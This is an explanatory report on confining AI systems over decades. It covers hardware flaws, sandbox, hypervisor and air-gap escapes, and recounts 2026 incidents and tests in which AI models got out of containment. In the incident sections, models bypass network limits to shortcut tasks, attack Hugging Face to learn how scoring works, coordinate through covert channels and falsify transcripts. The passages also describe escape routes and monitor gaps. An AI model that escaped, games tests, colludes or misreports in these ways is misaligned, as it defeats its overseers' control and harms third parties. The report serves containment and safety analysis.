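Designers also make ordinary mistakes. Manufacturers publish a list of known errors, or errata, for each processor and add to it for years after the processor goes on sale. In *RemembERR* (2022), Solt, Jattke and Razavi collected 2,563 entries for Intel Core and AMD processors released since 2008. Many entries repeat a mistake already listed for another processor generation. Most errata do little harm in practice, because they require an unusual combination of events and at worst crash the machine.

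A fault in AMD's second generation of EPYC server processors is particularly relevant to a box that must run for decades. The processors went on sale in August 2019, and AMD later disclosed that a core can hang about 1,044 days after the last restart. Running a machine continuously for a year or two would not have revealed this. AMD did not plan to fix the fault, but operators can avoid it by disabling a power-saving state or by restarting the server in time, which would mean at least ten restarts in thirty years.

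In August 2024, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany reported a more serious error, which they called GhostWrite. On the C910, a RISC-V processor from T-Head that had been on the market for several years, any program could write to any part of memory. No kernel, even a verified one, could prevent this, because the processor bypassed the mechanism that kernels use to separate programs. Owners could block it only by disabling a large group of the processor's instructions.

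New processors are complicated enough that such errors show no sign of ending. Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities on a single day in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Some fixes were still pending or unavailable. The total overstates the number of hardware errors because it includes flaws in drivers and other software, but a keeper who buys the processor has to trust much of that software too.

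### Cores that don't count

A correctly designed processor can still contain a defective core. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few such cores in every several thousand machines. The cores passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally gave wrong answers without warning. One of them encrypted data wrongly and made the matching mistake when decrypting it, so the error showed up only when another core tried to decrypt the data.

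A processor can return a wrong result without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta described a case in 2021 in which a core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba, of which about 3.6 in every 10,000 caused such errors.

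These odds are good for a single box with two processors. There is less than a 0.1% chance that either has such a defect, and a random error is much more likely to crash a program than to create a way out of containment. A company with 10,000 processors should expect three or four to be defective. Google's engineers saw some cores begin to fail long after installation, so a test on the day of purchase is not enough.

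Keepers can protect the most important decisions by computing them on two separate machines and proceeding only if the answers match. This catches random defects very well, but not design errors if both machines have the same type of processor.

### When someone else owns the machine room

Designs such as Airlock rely on processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory to keep out even the server's owner. These processors can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software the virtual machine is running. This approach, known in the industry as confidential computing, appeals to anyone who wants to run a valuable model on rented servers.

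In October 2025, three groups of researchers showed how little of this protection survives physical access to the server:

- In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues defeated the memory protection of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, using equipment that cost about $50.
- In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues obtained a secret key that Intel's SGX uses for attestation, with equipment costing less than $1,000.
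- In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended such attacks to DDR5 servers and to Intel's newer TDX. They could forge attestations, which also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing on graphics processors.

Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description of the products, but a remote keeper relies on attestation to check that the right software is guarding the model. If somebody at the data centre can forge the attestation, the keeper cannot tell a secure machine from a fake one. The confined AI could not carry out these attacks itself, because they require someone to handle the hardware with tools. They matter mainly because staff, intruders or a government with access to the building could use them to steal the weights.

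Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *SKYFALL*, a paper for a 2027 security conference, describes an attack that extracted data from confidential virtual machines on AMD processors using only privileged software on the host. The attack exploited gaps in AMD's fix for an earlier flaw. The November advisories from Intel and AMD also listed critical flaws in the software for TDX.

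Organizations that contain an AI system in a building they own, with staff they choose, can treat confidential computing as an additional layer of protection. Those that rent must rely on the landlord, and the building's ownership may change several times over thirty years.

### Time protection

Keepers could deal with timing channels more systematically if the operating system controlled timing as strictly as it controls memory. Ge, Chothia and colleagues proposed this in *Time Protection* (2018; conference paper 2019) and built a version of it into seL4. One of their two test cases is Lampson's confinement problem.

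Programs affect each other's timing because they share hardware that remembers what they did. If one program fills a cache, the next finds its own data missing and runs more slowly. Ge and colleagues therefore divide whatever hardware they can between programs and clean the rest each time the processor switches from one program to another:

1. The kernel partitions the large caches by giving each program memory that can only occupy that program's share of the cache.
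2. Each program gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code would also leave traces. The little kernel data that remains shared must follow a fixed pattern of access.
3. At every switch, the kernel flushes the caches and predictors inside the core, which are too small or too hidden to divide.
4. The kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed. Flushing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so without this padding the flush itself would carry a message.
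5. The kernel also disables or partitions interrupts (signals from devices that demand attention), since a program could otherwise time them to send a few bits.

The method slows the machine only slightly, but programs on different cores still compete for the connection to main memory, which current hardware cannot divide precisely enough. A confined program and its possible accomplices must therefore never run at the same time. The method also does not address heat, power use or radio emissions.

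The larger obstacle was the hardware. Ge, Yarom and Heiser found in *No Security Without Time Protection* that mainstream processors did not meet the requirements, and called them inherently insecure. X86 and Arm processors contain predictors that no documented instruction fully resets. Researchers then added such an instruction, called fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V core. It clears all the hidden state and waits for a set time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues report in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) that fence.t closed every known channel of this type on that core and added only 0.4% to the silicon.

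A clean reset also makes it possible to prove that one program's activity cannot affect another's timing. Nobody can predict the exact sequence of memory accesses on a modern processor, so Buckley and colleagues consider every location that a program might touch. They proved the result for an abstract system with a single core, provided that all of these locations lie within the program's own partition and the hardware meets a list of requirements. They had yet to show that seL4 is such a system.

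Verifying time protection for seL4 has proved slow. In June 2026, Sison explained in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that the original plan would have broken more than 685 steps in the existing proofs, so the team had switched to a less disruptive approach. A month later, Sison reported in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the team was still working on the proof for seL4's abstract specification and had not yet extended it to the C code.

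Both talks also covered a problem that any useful box would face. Its keepers may want to send files in through shared memory while letting nothing out. But when the confined program reads a file, it changes what is in the cache, and the sender can detect this by timing, so reading alone sends a signal out of the box. Copying each file instead is slow, reserving part of the cache wastes space, and one software method of clearing the cache still leaks. The team is now trying research hardware that can flush just one partition of the shared cache.

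None of this helps people who buy commercial processors. RISC-V International has set up a group to propose a timing fence as a standard instruction, according to its *Timing Fences Task Group TG Charter*. Its list of *Ratified ISA Extensions* does not yet include such an instruction.

Lau and colleagues instead verified a processor, proving that the exact timing of a small RISC-V-style design depends only on information that its specification allows to leak. The design executes instructions speculatively, and the proof covers unknown timing channels as well as known ones. But the processor runs a reduced set of instructions, one thread at a time, and the proof excludes power use and physical attacks. A processor like this might one day control what leaves a box, but it is a long way from one that could run a large AI model.

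### What decades do to hardware

Electronic parts wear out even if nobody attacks them. Transistors slow down with use, current gradually displaces metal in the wiring, and fans and power supplies fail. The failure rate can be high in machines that run AI. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 220 of them to faults in the processors or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would develop a fault each year, assuming each interruption involved a different one. Some of them would have needed only a restart.

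A worn machine can malfunction before it stops working. In 2017, Intel disclosed that a timing circuit in its Atom C2000 processors could degrade and eventually fail. Cisco had used an affected part in firewalls and routers, and warned customers that these devices could begin to fail after about 18 months. A dead firewall that blocks all traffic is safe, but staff under pressure to restore service may install whatever replacement they can find.

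Each replacement may also behave in ways that nobody has studied. VUSec's *Training Solo* reports that Intel's recent Lion Cove core needed a microcode repair for a prediction flaw. Switching to a different family of processors is no safer. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that three commercial designs, including the C910, are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. Software defences developed for x86 and Arm do not transfer directly, so someone who moved to RISC-V to escape Intel's problems would have had fewer repairs available for the same problems.

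Keepers who replaced their servers every six years would use five generations of hardware in thirty years. If they instead stored enough identical spares to last that long, they would at least know the hardware's faults well. But manufacturers eventually stop issuing microcode fixes for old processors, while researchers keep finding flaws in them.

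## How do programs get out of sandboxes and virtual machines?

Most published escapes from sandboxes and virtual machines have exploited software flaws or configuration mistakes rather than processor faults. The software flaws cluster in a few places. In 2016 and 2017, about two-thirds of the published flaws in two widely used hypervisors were in the code that manages memory or simulates devices. An AI's keepers can remove much of that code, but the hypervisor still relies on whatever runs beneath it. In 2026, a researcher attacked an unusually well-hardened commercial sandbox and found a critical flaw at that lower level.

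### Six layers that can fail

Containers are vulnerable to escapes because their programs share the host's kernel, which has millions of lines of code. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that rents out sandboxes for running AI agents' code, puts each container inside a microVM and does not treat the container itself as a security boundary. It assumes hostile code will take over both the container and the guest kernel.

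Software inside a virtual machine sends input directly to the code that simulates the machine's devices. In *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013) attributed the number of flaws in this code to the variety of devices it simulates. QEMU, which simulates devices for both hypervisors they studied, can imitate many kinds of device and several models of each. Insinuator's *Analysis of Hypervisor Breakouts* (2013) lists well-known breakouts, including one through VMware's 3D graphics in 2009 and one through KVM's simulated hardware in 2011.

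Memory management is hard to get right because each virtual machine behaves as if it had the computer's memory to itself. The hypervisor has to match the addresses the guest uses to real ones, and update the matches as the guest rearranges its memory. An error may give the guest access to memory that belongs to the hypervisor or to another customer. Many processors can now do this matching in hardware, so the hypervisor no longer needs some of its most complicated code.

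Hosts also run helper services, such as file sharing between guest and host or web pages for administrators. These services often have broad privileges on the host, although the virtual machines would run without them. The oldest breakout on Insinuator's list, from 2007, exploited a flaw in VMware's helper tools.

If a sandbox has any network access, its operators need rules about where programs may connect. A program that finds a gap in those rules can send data out without breaking the sandbox. The rules govern only the first connection, so the operators do not control what an approved server does next. In October 2026 the security company AIR reported that data could leave Vercel's sandbox without the sandbox contacting an unapproved server (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited this, but said Vercel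 did not yet know how to fix it.

Sometimes a program gets out because the operators have given it too much access, even though every component works correctly. They may give a test program an administrator's password, or forget to close a connection they opened during a repair. People change these settings often, usually to get something working, so mistakes accumulate. Vulnerability databases generally don't list such mistakes, because the product has no flaw. Published frequencies therefore leave out what may be one of the most common routes.

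### How often each layer fails

The best counts of hypervisor flaws cover Xen, which runs directly on the hardware, and KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. Perez-Botero and colleagues categorized all the flaws published for either one up to July 2012. *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues, 2019) did the same for 2016 and 2017, with almost the same categories. The table adds together the counts for the two hypervisors and merges the smaller categories.

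| Part of the hypervisor | Up to July 2012 | 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated devices and networking | 35 (36%) | 28 (27%) |
| Memory management | 6 (6%) | 39 (38%) |
| Simulated processors, interrupts and timers | 23 (24%) | 20 (19%) |
| Handling of guests' requests for privileged operations | 9 (9%) | 7 (7%) |
| Management software and add-ons | 24 (25%) | 9 (9%) |
| Total | 97 | 103 |

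Xen accounts for most of the rise in memory flaws, with 34 of the 39. Chandramouli and colleagues point to a mode in which Xen manages guests' memory with complex software instead of relying on the processor's support for virtual machines. Keepers who avoided that mode would avoid many of these flaws. Management software was also a problem mainly for Xen, and keepers can leave most of it out.

Such counts depend partly on where people looked for flaws. Xen had four times as many reported flaws as KVM, and Chandramouli and colleagues suggest that one reason is that Xen had more users. Also, not every published flaw allows an escape. Of the 103 flaws from 2016 and 2017, 58 could at worst crash something or make it unavailable, while 36 could give an attacker extra privilege, in some cases perhaps only within the guest.

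An attacker inside a virtual machine could trigger 98 of the 103 flaws, which is more worrying for an AI box. Cutting the machine off from the outside world would have done almost nothing to prevent this.

A student thesis by Culda, *A Cross-Hypervisor Analysis of Recurrent Vulnerability Categories in Virtualization Subsystems*, covers a longer period and adds the commercial hypervisors from VMware and Microsoft. It counts 1,536 flaws from 2009 to 2024. Culda sorted them with a program that was right only 77% of the time in testing, so the breakdown by layer is weak evidence and the totals are more useful. KVM had 235 flaws, or about 15 a year, compared with 10 a year in the figures from Chandramouli and colleagues.

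At those rates, KVM would have between 300 and 440 published flaws over thirty years. Only 3 of the 20 KVM flaws from 2016 and 2017 allowed an attacker to gain privileges. If that proportion held (and 20 is a small sample), roughly 45 to 65 of the thirty-year total would be this serious. Operators would have to patch each of these before the confined system found it.

Similar figures for containers are harder to find. Gkortzis, Rizou and Spinellis, in *An empirical analysis of vulnerabilities in virtualization technologies*, noted that earlier research had not systematically analysed known flaws across both hypervisors and containers. Counting flaws in container software alone would also miss the main risk, since a flaw almost anywhere in the shared kernel could let a program escape.

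### What people have broken for money

Contests and bounties test whether anyone can break out of sandboxes and virtual machines. The Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, a hacking contest where it buys successful attacks and reports the flaws to the manufacturers. The Berlin contest paid $1,078,750 for 28 new flaws in 2025 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*) and $1,298,250 for 47 in 2026 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The table gives the virtualisation results from the final day of each contest, followed by the main result of Vercel's bounty programme for its sandbox.

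| When | Target | Outcome | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | VMware ESXi, a hypervisor for servers | Broken | $112,500 |
| May 2025 | VMware Workstation, a hypervisor for desktop computers | Broken | $80,000 |
| May 2025 | A virtual machine, together with Windows | Broken | $70,000 |
| May 2025 | Nvidia Container Toolkit | Broken | $30,000 |
| May 2026 | VMware ESXi, with an extra prize for reaching another customer | Broken | $200,000 |
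| May 2026 | VMware ESXi | Attack failed in the time allowed | None |
| August to September 2026 | Vercel Sandbox | Host memory read on the live service | $50,000 |

Teams enter Pwn2Own when they believe they already have a working attack, so five successes in six attempts is not an attacker's general chance of success against a hypervisor. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reported 24 new flaws on the first day alone, which would hardly be possible if teams started looking when the contest opened. The time on stage is therefore a poor guide to how long the search took.

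The prizes are more informative, because they show what skilled people will accept for a new escape. Someone trying to steal a frontier model could easily afford $200,000. Researchers also broke ESXi in both years, the second time after its maker had every reason to look for more flaws. One of the flaws used against ESXi in 2025 had already appeared in another entry. Judging by RAND's older data, such an overlap is unusual, but contestants who prepare for the same few targets may be more likely to find the same flaws.

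Vercel's challenge is closer to the case of a confined AI, since entrants could run any code inside the sandbox. It ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and offered up to $1 million in total, with a limit of $50,000 per report. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai won the $50,000 maximum, according to *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026). The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw Yibelo reported as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

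On 3 October, Vercel's chief executive described PwnEscape as a flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The Hacker News' fuller account, *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), places the flaw in the host Linux kernel's networking code. The difference matters when choosing a sandbox. Vercel used Firecracker microVMs, but even a perfect microVM would not have helped, because the flaw was in the host kernel.

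Vercel confirmed the attack could read host memory on its live service, but said no report in the challenge had shown anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo took full control of a host only on laboratory machines set up to match Vercel's. Researchers have since used the flaw to break fully out of Firecracker, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. Nobody had reported a real attack when the flaw became public in October.

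One finding cannot establish an annual failure rate, particularly when many experts attack at once for a large reward, but it does make a hazard of 0.1% a year hard to believe for a sandbox of this type. Yibelo's firm found no mistake in Vercel's settings and considered the sandbox more hardened than normal. The firm's main tool for reasoning about the code was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial AI model, with people directing the work and checking the results. Keepers might well want to confine a model at least that capable.

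### How the types of isolation compare

The table below compares five types of isolation by code size and attack surface. A separation kernel, such as seL4, is a small kernel that does little except keep programs apart. The figure for containers comes from Heiser's comparison of conventional kernels with microkernels.

| Isolation | Code that the barrier depends on | What the confined program can send input to | Example of a failure |
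|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, around 10 million lines | Much of that kernel | Nvidia Container Toolkit, 2025 |
| Full virtual machine | A hypervisor of 100,000 lines or more, a device simulator and usually a conventional kernel | Many simulated devices, memory management and helper services | VMware ESXi, 2025 and 2026 |
| MicroVM | A much smaller device simulator, but still the hypervisor and host kernel | A few simulated devices, and the host code that handles their data | Vercel Sandbox, 2026 |
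| Separation kernel | About 10,000 lines for seL4, plus any drivers | A small set of kernel requests, and any programs it may contact | seL4's unproved x86 version for virtual machines, fixed in 2026 |
| Air-gapped machine | No software barrier to the outside | Whatever staff carry out, and anything that reads it | Espionage malware on USB drives |

Curl's record is one known vulnerability per 940 lines of code. At that density, 10 million lines would contain more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and 100,000 lines would contain about 106. Most would be out of a confined program's reach or useless for getting out, but moving from a container to a virtual machine still removes a lot of exposed code, and moving to a microVM removes more.

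Some evidence suggests that the extra step helps. Antipov mentions a September test in which an AI agent found ways out of a full virtual machine but could not complete an escape from Firecracker. Vercel's result a few weeks later suggests a limit to this approach. Designers can keep shrinking the microVM, but each packet it sends still passes through a conventional kernel on the host unless they replace that kernel or remove the network.

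A separation kernel is another way to isolate programs, though the proofs for seL4, one such kernel, do not yet cover the many-core servers that large models need. An air gap removes the network connection but does not separate programs on the same machine. Operators would still want a virtual machine or a separation kernel on an air-gapped machine to protect the weights and monitoring software from programs the model writes.

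### The record of air gaps

Air-gapped networks have failed repeatedly, usually because someone carried something across the gap. The security company ESET reviewed 17 families of espionage malware built to attack isolated networks, which were discovered over 15 years. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, SecurityWeek reported. Four emerged in a single year.

ESET counted only malware that maintained a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so its result doesn't cover attacks that needed no further contact. Other cases still fit the pattern. Investigators of the Stuxnet attack on Iranian nuclear equipment found evidence that somebody had physically planted the malware (CIS, *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*). The group GoldenJackal later stole data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, again with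 USB drives (TechRadar, *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*).

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the number of air-gapped networks is unknown and governments have good reasons not to announce break-ins. The attackers were also mostly outsiders trying to get in, often with a state's resources. An AI system trying to get out would start inside the network, but it could use the same drives.

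If an isolated system needs updates, staff must sometimes carry them across the air gap. At one update a month, they cross it 360 times in thirty years. If, for illustration, each crossing had a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying in something harmful undetected, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 3.5%. That is more than the total risk of about 3% that a hazard of 0.1% a year allows over the same period.

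Keepers could cross the air gap less often by installing fewer updates. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". Old software is still less dangerous behind an air gap than on a network, because an outsider has to get malware into the building before using a flaw. The confined AI could use the same flaw immediately and might take over the machine it runs on, but it would still have no connection to the outside.

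The system's results would still have to leave by some route. Staff would probably carry results out far more often than they brought updates in, so if every transfer were equally risky, the results would be the greater danger.

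## What have AI systems done when they were confined?

Until 2026, almost all the evidence about escapes came from human attackers. That year, AI models repeatedly got past the limits people had set for them. In some cases researchers had told them to, which tests whether a model can escape. In other cases the models were doing a different task, which also gives some evidence about whether a model would try.

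Models that went beyond their limits without being told to mostly used network access that people had allowed or failed to block. Researchers also told models to attack stronger barriers, and the models broke some of them.

### Models told to escape

In April, Anthropic described a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A simulated user gave the model a secured computer and told it to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. The computer was meant to reach only a few chosen services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

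The model's weights were on a separate system with stronger protection, and nothing in the test showed that the model could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems. In a harder test by outside evaluators, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. In the September test that Antipov mentioned, an AI agent also failed to get out of Firecracker.

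Results from October are less reassuring. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environments in which it trains new ones. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that they escaped from a virtual machine, of a kind OpenAI describes as hardened, and ran code on the host. Agents on separate tasks also passed messages through the timing of a processor cache. Once OpenAI was monitoring that channel, they used shared storage instead. Lampson warned about such channels in 1973.

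### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model carried out most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and did not intend to release it.

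OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability in the test. The agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a container with no direct internet access. But the containers could fetch software from a shared internal server, which could reach the internet. Flaws in that server gave the agents a way to get online, and they also used the server to leave messages for one another.

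Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied some private data to public pages. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

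The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the message board. A small proportion of that many agents can be enough to cause a serious escape.

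The agents were trying to pass the test and had found a way to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how answers were obtained.

Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join, but this gave limited protection because the others could still share discoveries and continue.

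OpenAI missed several earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down the shared server. Staff removed the agents' access and fixed the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

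Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the break-in.

OpenAI says its reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. It also found that its normal product instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. A hundredfold reduction would have left roughly seven attackers out of 700. Seven agents might not have managed the same attack, but a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

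METR's account has limits because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and did not check OpenAI's own report. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, always on a small scale. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if OpenAI's systems kept a separate record that the agents could not alter. Anyone containing an AI system would want such a record, which is one reason Airlock puts its policing software in a separate virtual machine.

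### Other models that left their limits

Mythos Preview had already bypassed network restrictions during training without being told to escape. It did this to download data that gave it a shortcut on its tasks. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for its task.

Even a rate that low would matter over decades. A system that performed 100 tasks a day would perform about 1.1 million in thirty years. If it got past its network restrictions in 0.01% of them, it would do so about 110 times.

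Early versions of the model also caused a few dozen significant incidents while Anthropic's staff were using them. In some of these, the model found credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. The model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed or a fault blocked its work. OpenAI's agents first attacked the shared server for a similar reason. On 8 May, one of them could not download files it needed for a spreadsheet task. These cases suggest that keepers could reduce escape attempts by checking that tasks are possible and giving the model an acceptable way to stop.

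Short tests may not reveal this behaviour. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from most internal use for 24 hours while a small group tested it, but the most worrying actions appeared only in later use. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and believes the final version is much improved.

Other developers disclosed incidents after OpenAI did. According to 程, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. During a test in July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website, read information there and changed a database.

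In August, AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 19 unauthorised actions online in ten rounds of its tests, 程 reports. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that since the July attack, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents of unauthorised activity online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

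### The escape of 20 September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring, and disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it worked on these safeguards. On 20 September, another model got online.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model was practising search tasks during training and should have seen only a stored copy of the web. A gap in the filtering of internet address lookups let it send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

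Asking a chatbot questions was a minor escape compared with July's attack, but the full extent of that weekend's activity is less certain. Kahn reported that the research firm Transluce AI had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

The incident also undermined OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. It relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring to catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring caught this attempt but did not stop the model. OpenAI ended the training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

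### Which barriers failed?

The table covers the cases where the model's way out is known. It omits Meta's July incident, AISI's tests, and the three incidents Anthropic found in its records, because the published summaries describe what the models did but not which barriers they passed.

| Case | Told to escape? | Way out | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, test reported in April | Yes | An attack on network restrictions | Broad internet access, and details of the method posted online |
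| Mythos Preview, during training | No | The same method | Data downloaded to shortcut tasks |
| OpenAI agents, July | No | Flaws in a server they had permission to use | Break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| OpenAI model, 20 September | No | A gap in the network filter | Questions sent to a public chatbot |
| Test mentioned by Antipov | Yes | Flaws in a full virtual machine | Escape from that machine, but not from Firecracker |
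| OpenAI's tests reported in October | Yes | Flaws in a hardened virtual machine | Code run on the host |

In the three cases where nobody had told the model to escape, it reached the internet through a connection that people had opened or had not fully blocked. The September model found a mistake in the settings. The July agents are harder to classify because they had permission to use the shared server but had to exploit previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Some also broke out of containers, in one instance through a Linux flaw that was already public.

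None of these three cases is known to have depended on breaking out of a virtual machine. The models may have taken an easier route, so the cases don't show that virtual machines are safe. OpenAI's October tests show that strong models can sometimes break a hardened virtual machine when told to try. If keepers close every easier route, a persistent system may try to break the virtual machine instead.

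These cases provide little evidence about full isolation, because all of the systems ran on machines with some working connection to other systems. Running them on machines with no network would have prevented every internet connection in the table, but it would not have stopped an agent from taking over the host or reading data stored there.

### Are models getting better at escaping?

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models in outside evaluators' cybersecurity tests. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on a network that runs industrial equipment or find a new way out of the patched sandbox. These results are minimum estimates of its ability, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and write.

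Six months later, OpenAI's strongest models were breaking out of hardened virtual machines. The two sets of tests used different models and sandboxes, so we cannot use them to measure how fast the ability to escape is growing, but their results are consistent with the jump Carlini and colleagues measured in attacks on Firefox.

Giving a model more time to work can also increase the risk. In July, OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. An hour-long containment test may therefore underestimate what the same model would do in a month.

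OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to match the July agents' abilities soon. People running such models could attack the containment system from outside while the confined model attacks it from inside.

### What OpenAI changed

In response to the July attack, OpenAI moved the affected type of research into microVMs and removed the shared software server from that environment. It also required reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that monitoring during development required 20% extra computing.

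On 28 September, after that month's escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make these documents as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

In October, OpenAI ended live internet access for frontier models in training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the decision to the series of incidents. The models now search a large collection of stored web pages, so they can still practise some of the work customers will want from them.

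The September model was also supposed to use stored pages, so the new rule depends on better enforcement. OpenAI has added several layers of isolation and uses its strongest models to keep testing them. The testing should find some mistakes before a model in training does, but it will be less useful if that model is more capable than the models testing the isolation.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models, described in its *Control Room*. It covers every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The models also stop if the control system goes down, which is sensible given that the shutdown mechanism failed in September and the model kept going.

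A fast halt shortens an escape but cannot undo it. For example, it would not have removed the software that the July agents had installed on Hugging Face's machines. The 35-second limit also excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

In September, the model ran for about 165 minutes after getting online. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If detection again took 15 minutes and staff used the full half hour, the new system would stop the model after about 46 minutes. Copying a terabyte of weights in that time would require a connection of about 3 gigabits per second, but sending out a password would take almost no time.

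By November, OpenAI had set its systems to stop a job without waiting for a human decision if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If detection again took 15 minutes, this would end the escape after about 16 minutes. Someone may still have to decide whether to stop a job after a less clear-cut alert, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they let ExploitGym continue.

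## Would people and institutions keep the box closed?

When OpenAI's staff let ExploitGym continue after an alert, containment depended on their decisions as much as on the sandboxes. A confined system might persuade such staff to open the box. Staff might also relax the rules for ordinary business reasons, or somebody might steal the model. Persuasion has attracted the most debate, but the best-documented failures of long-lived safety systems involve habit, budgets and procedural mistakes.

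### The AI-box games

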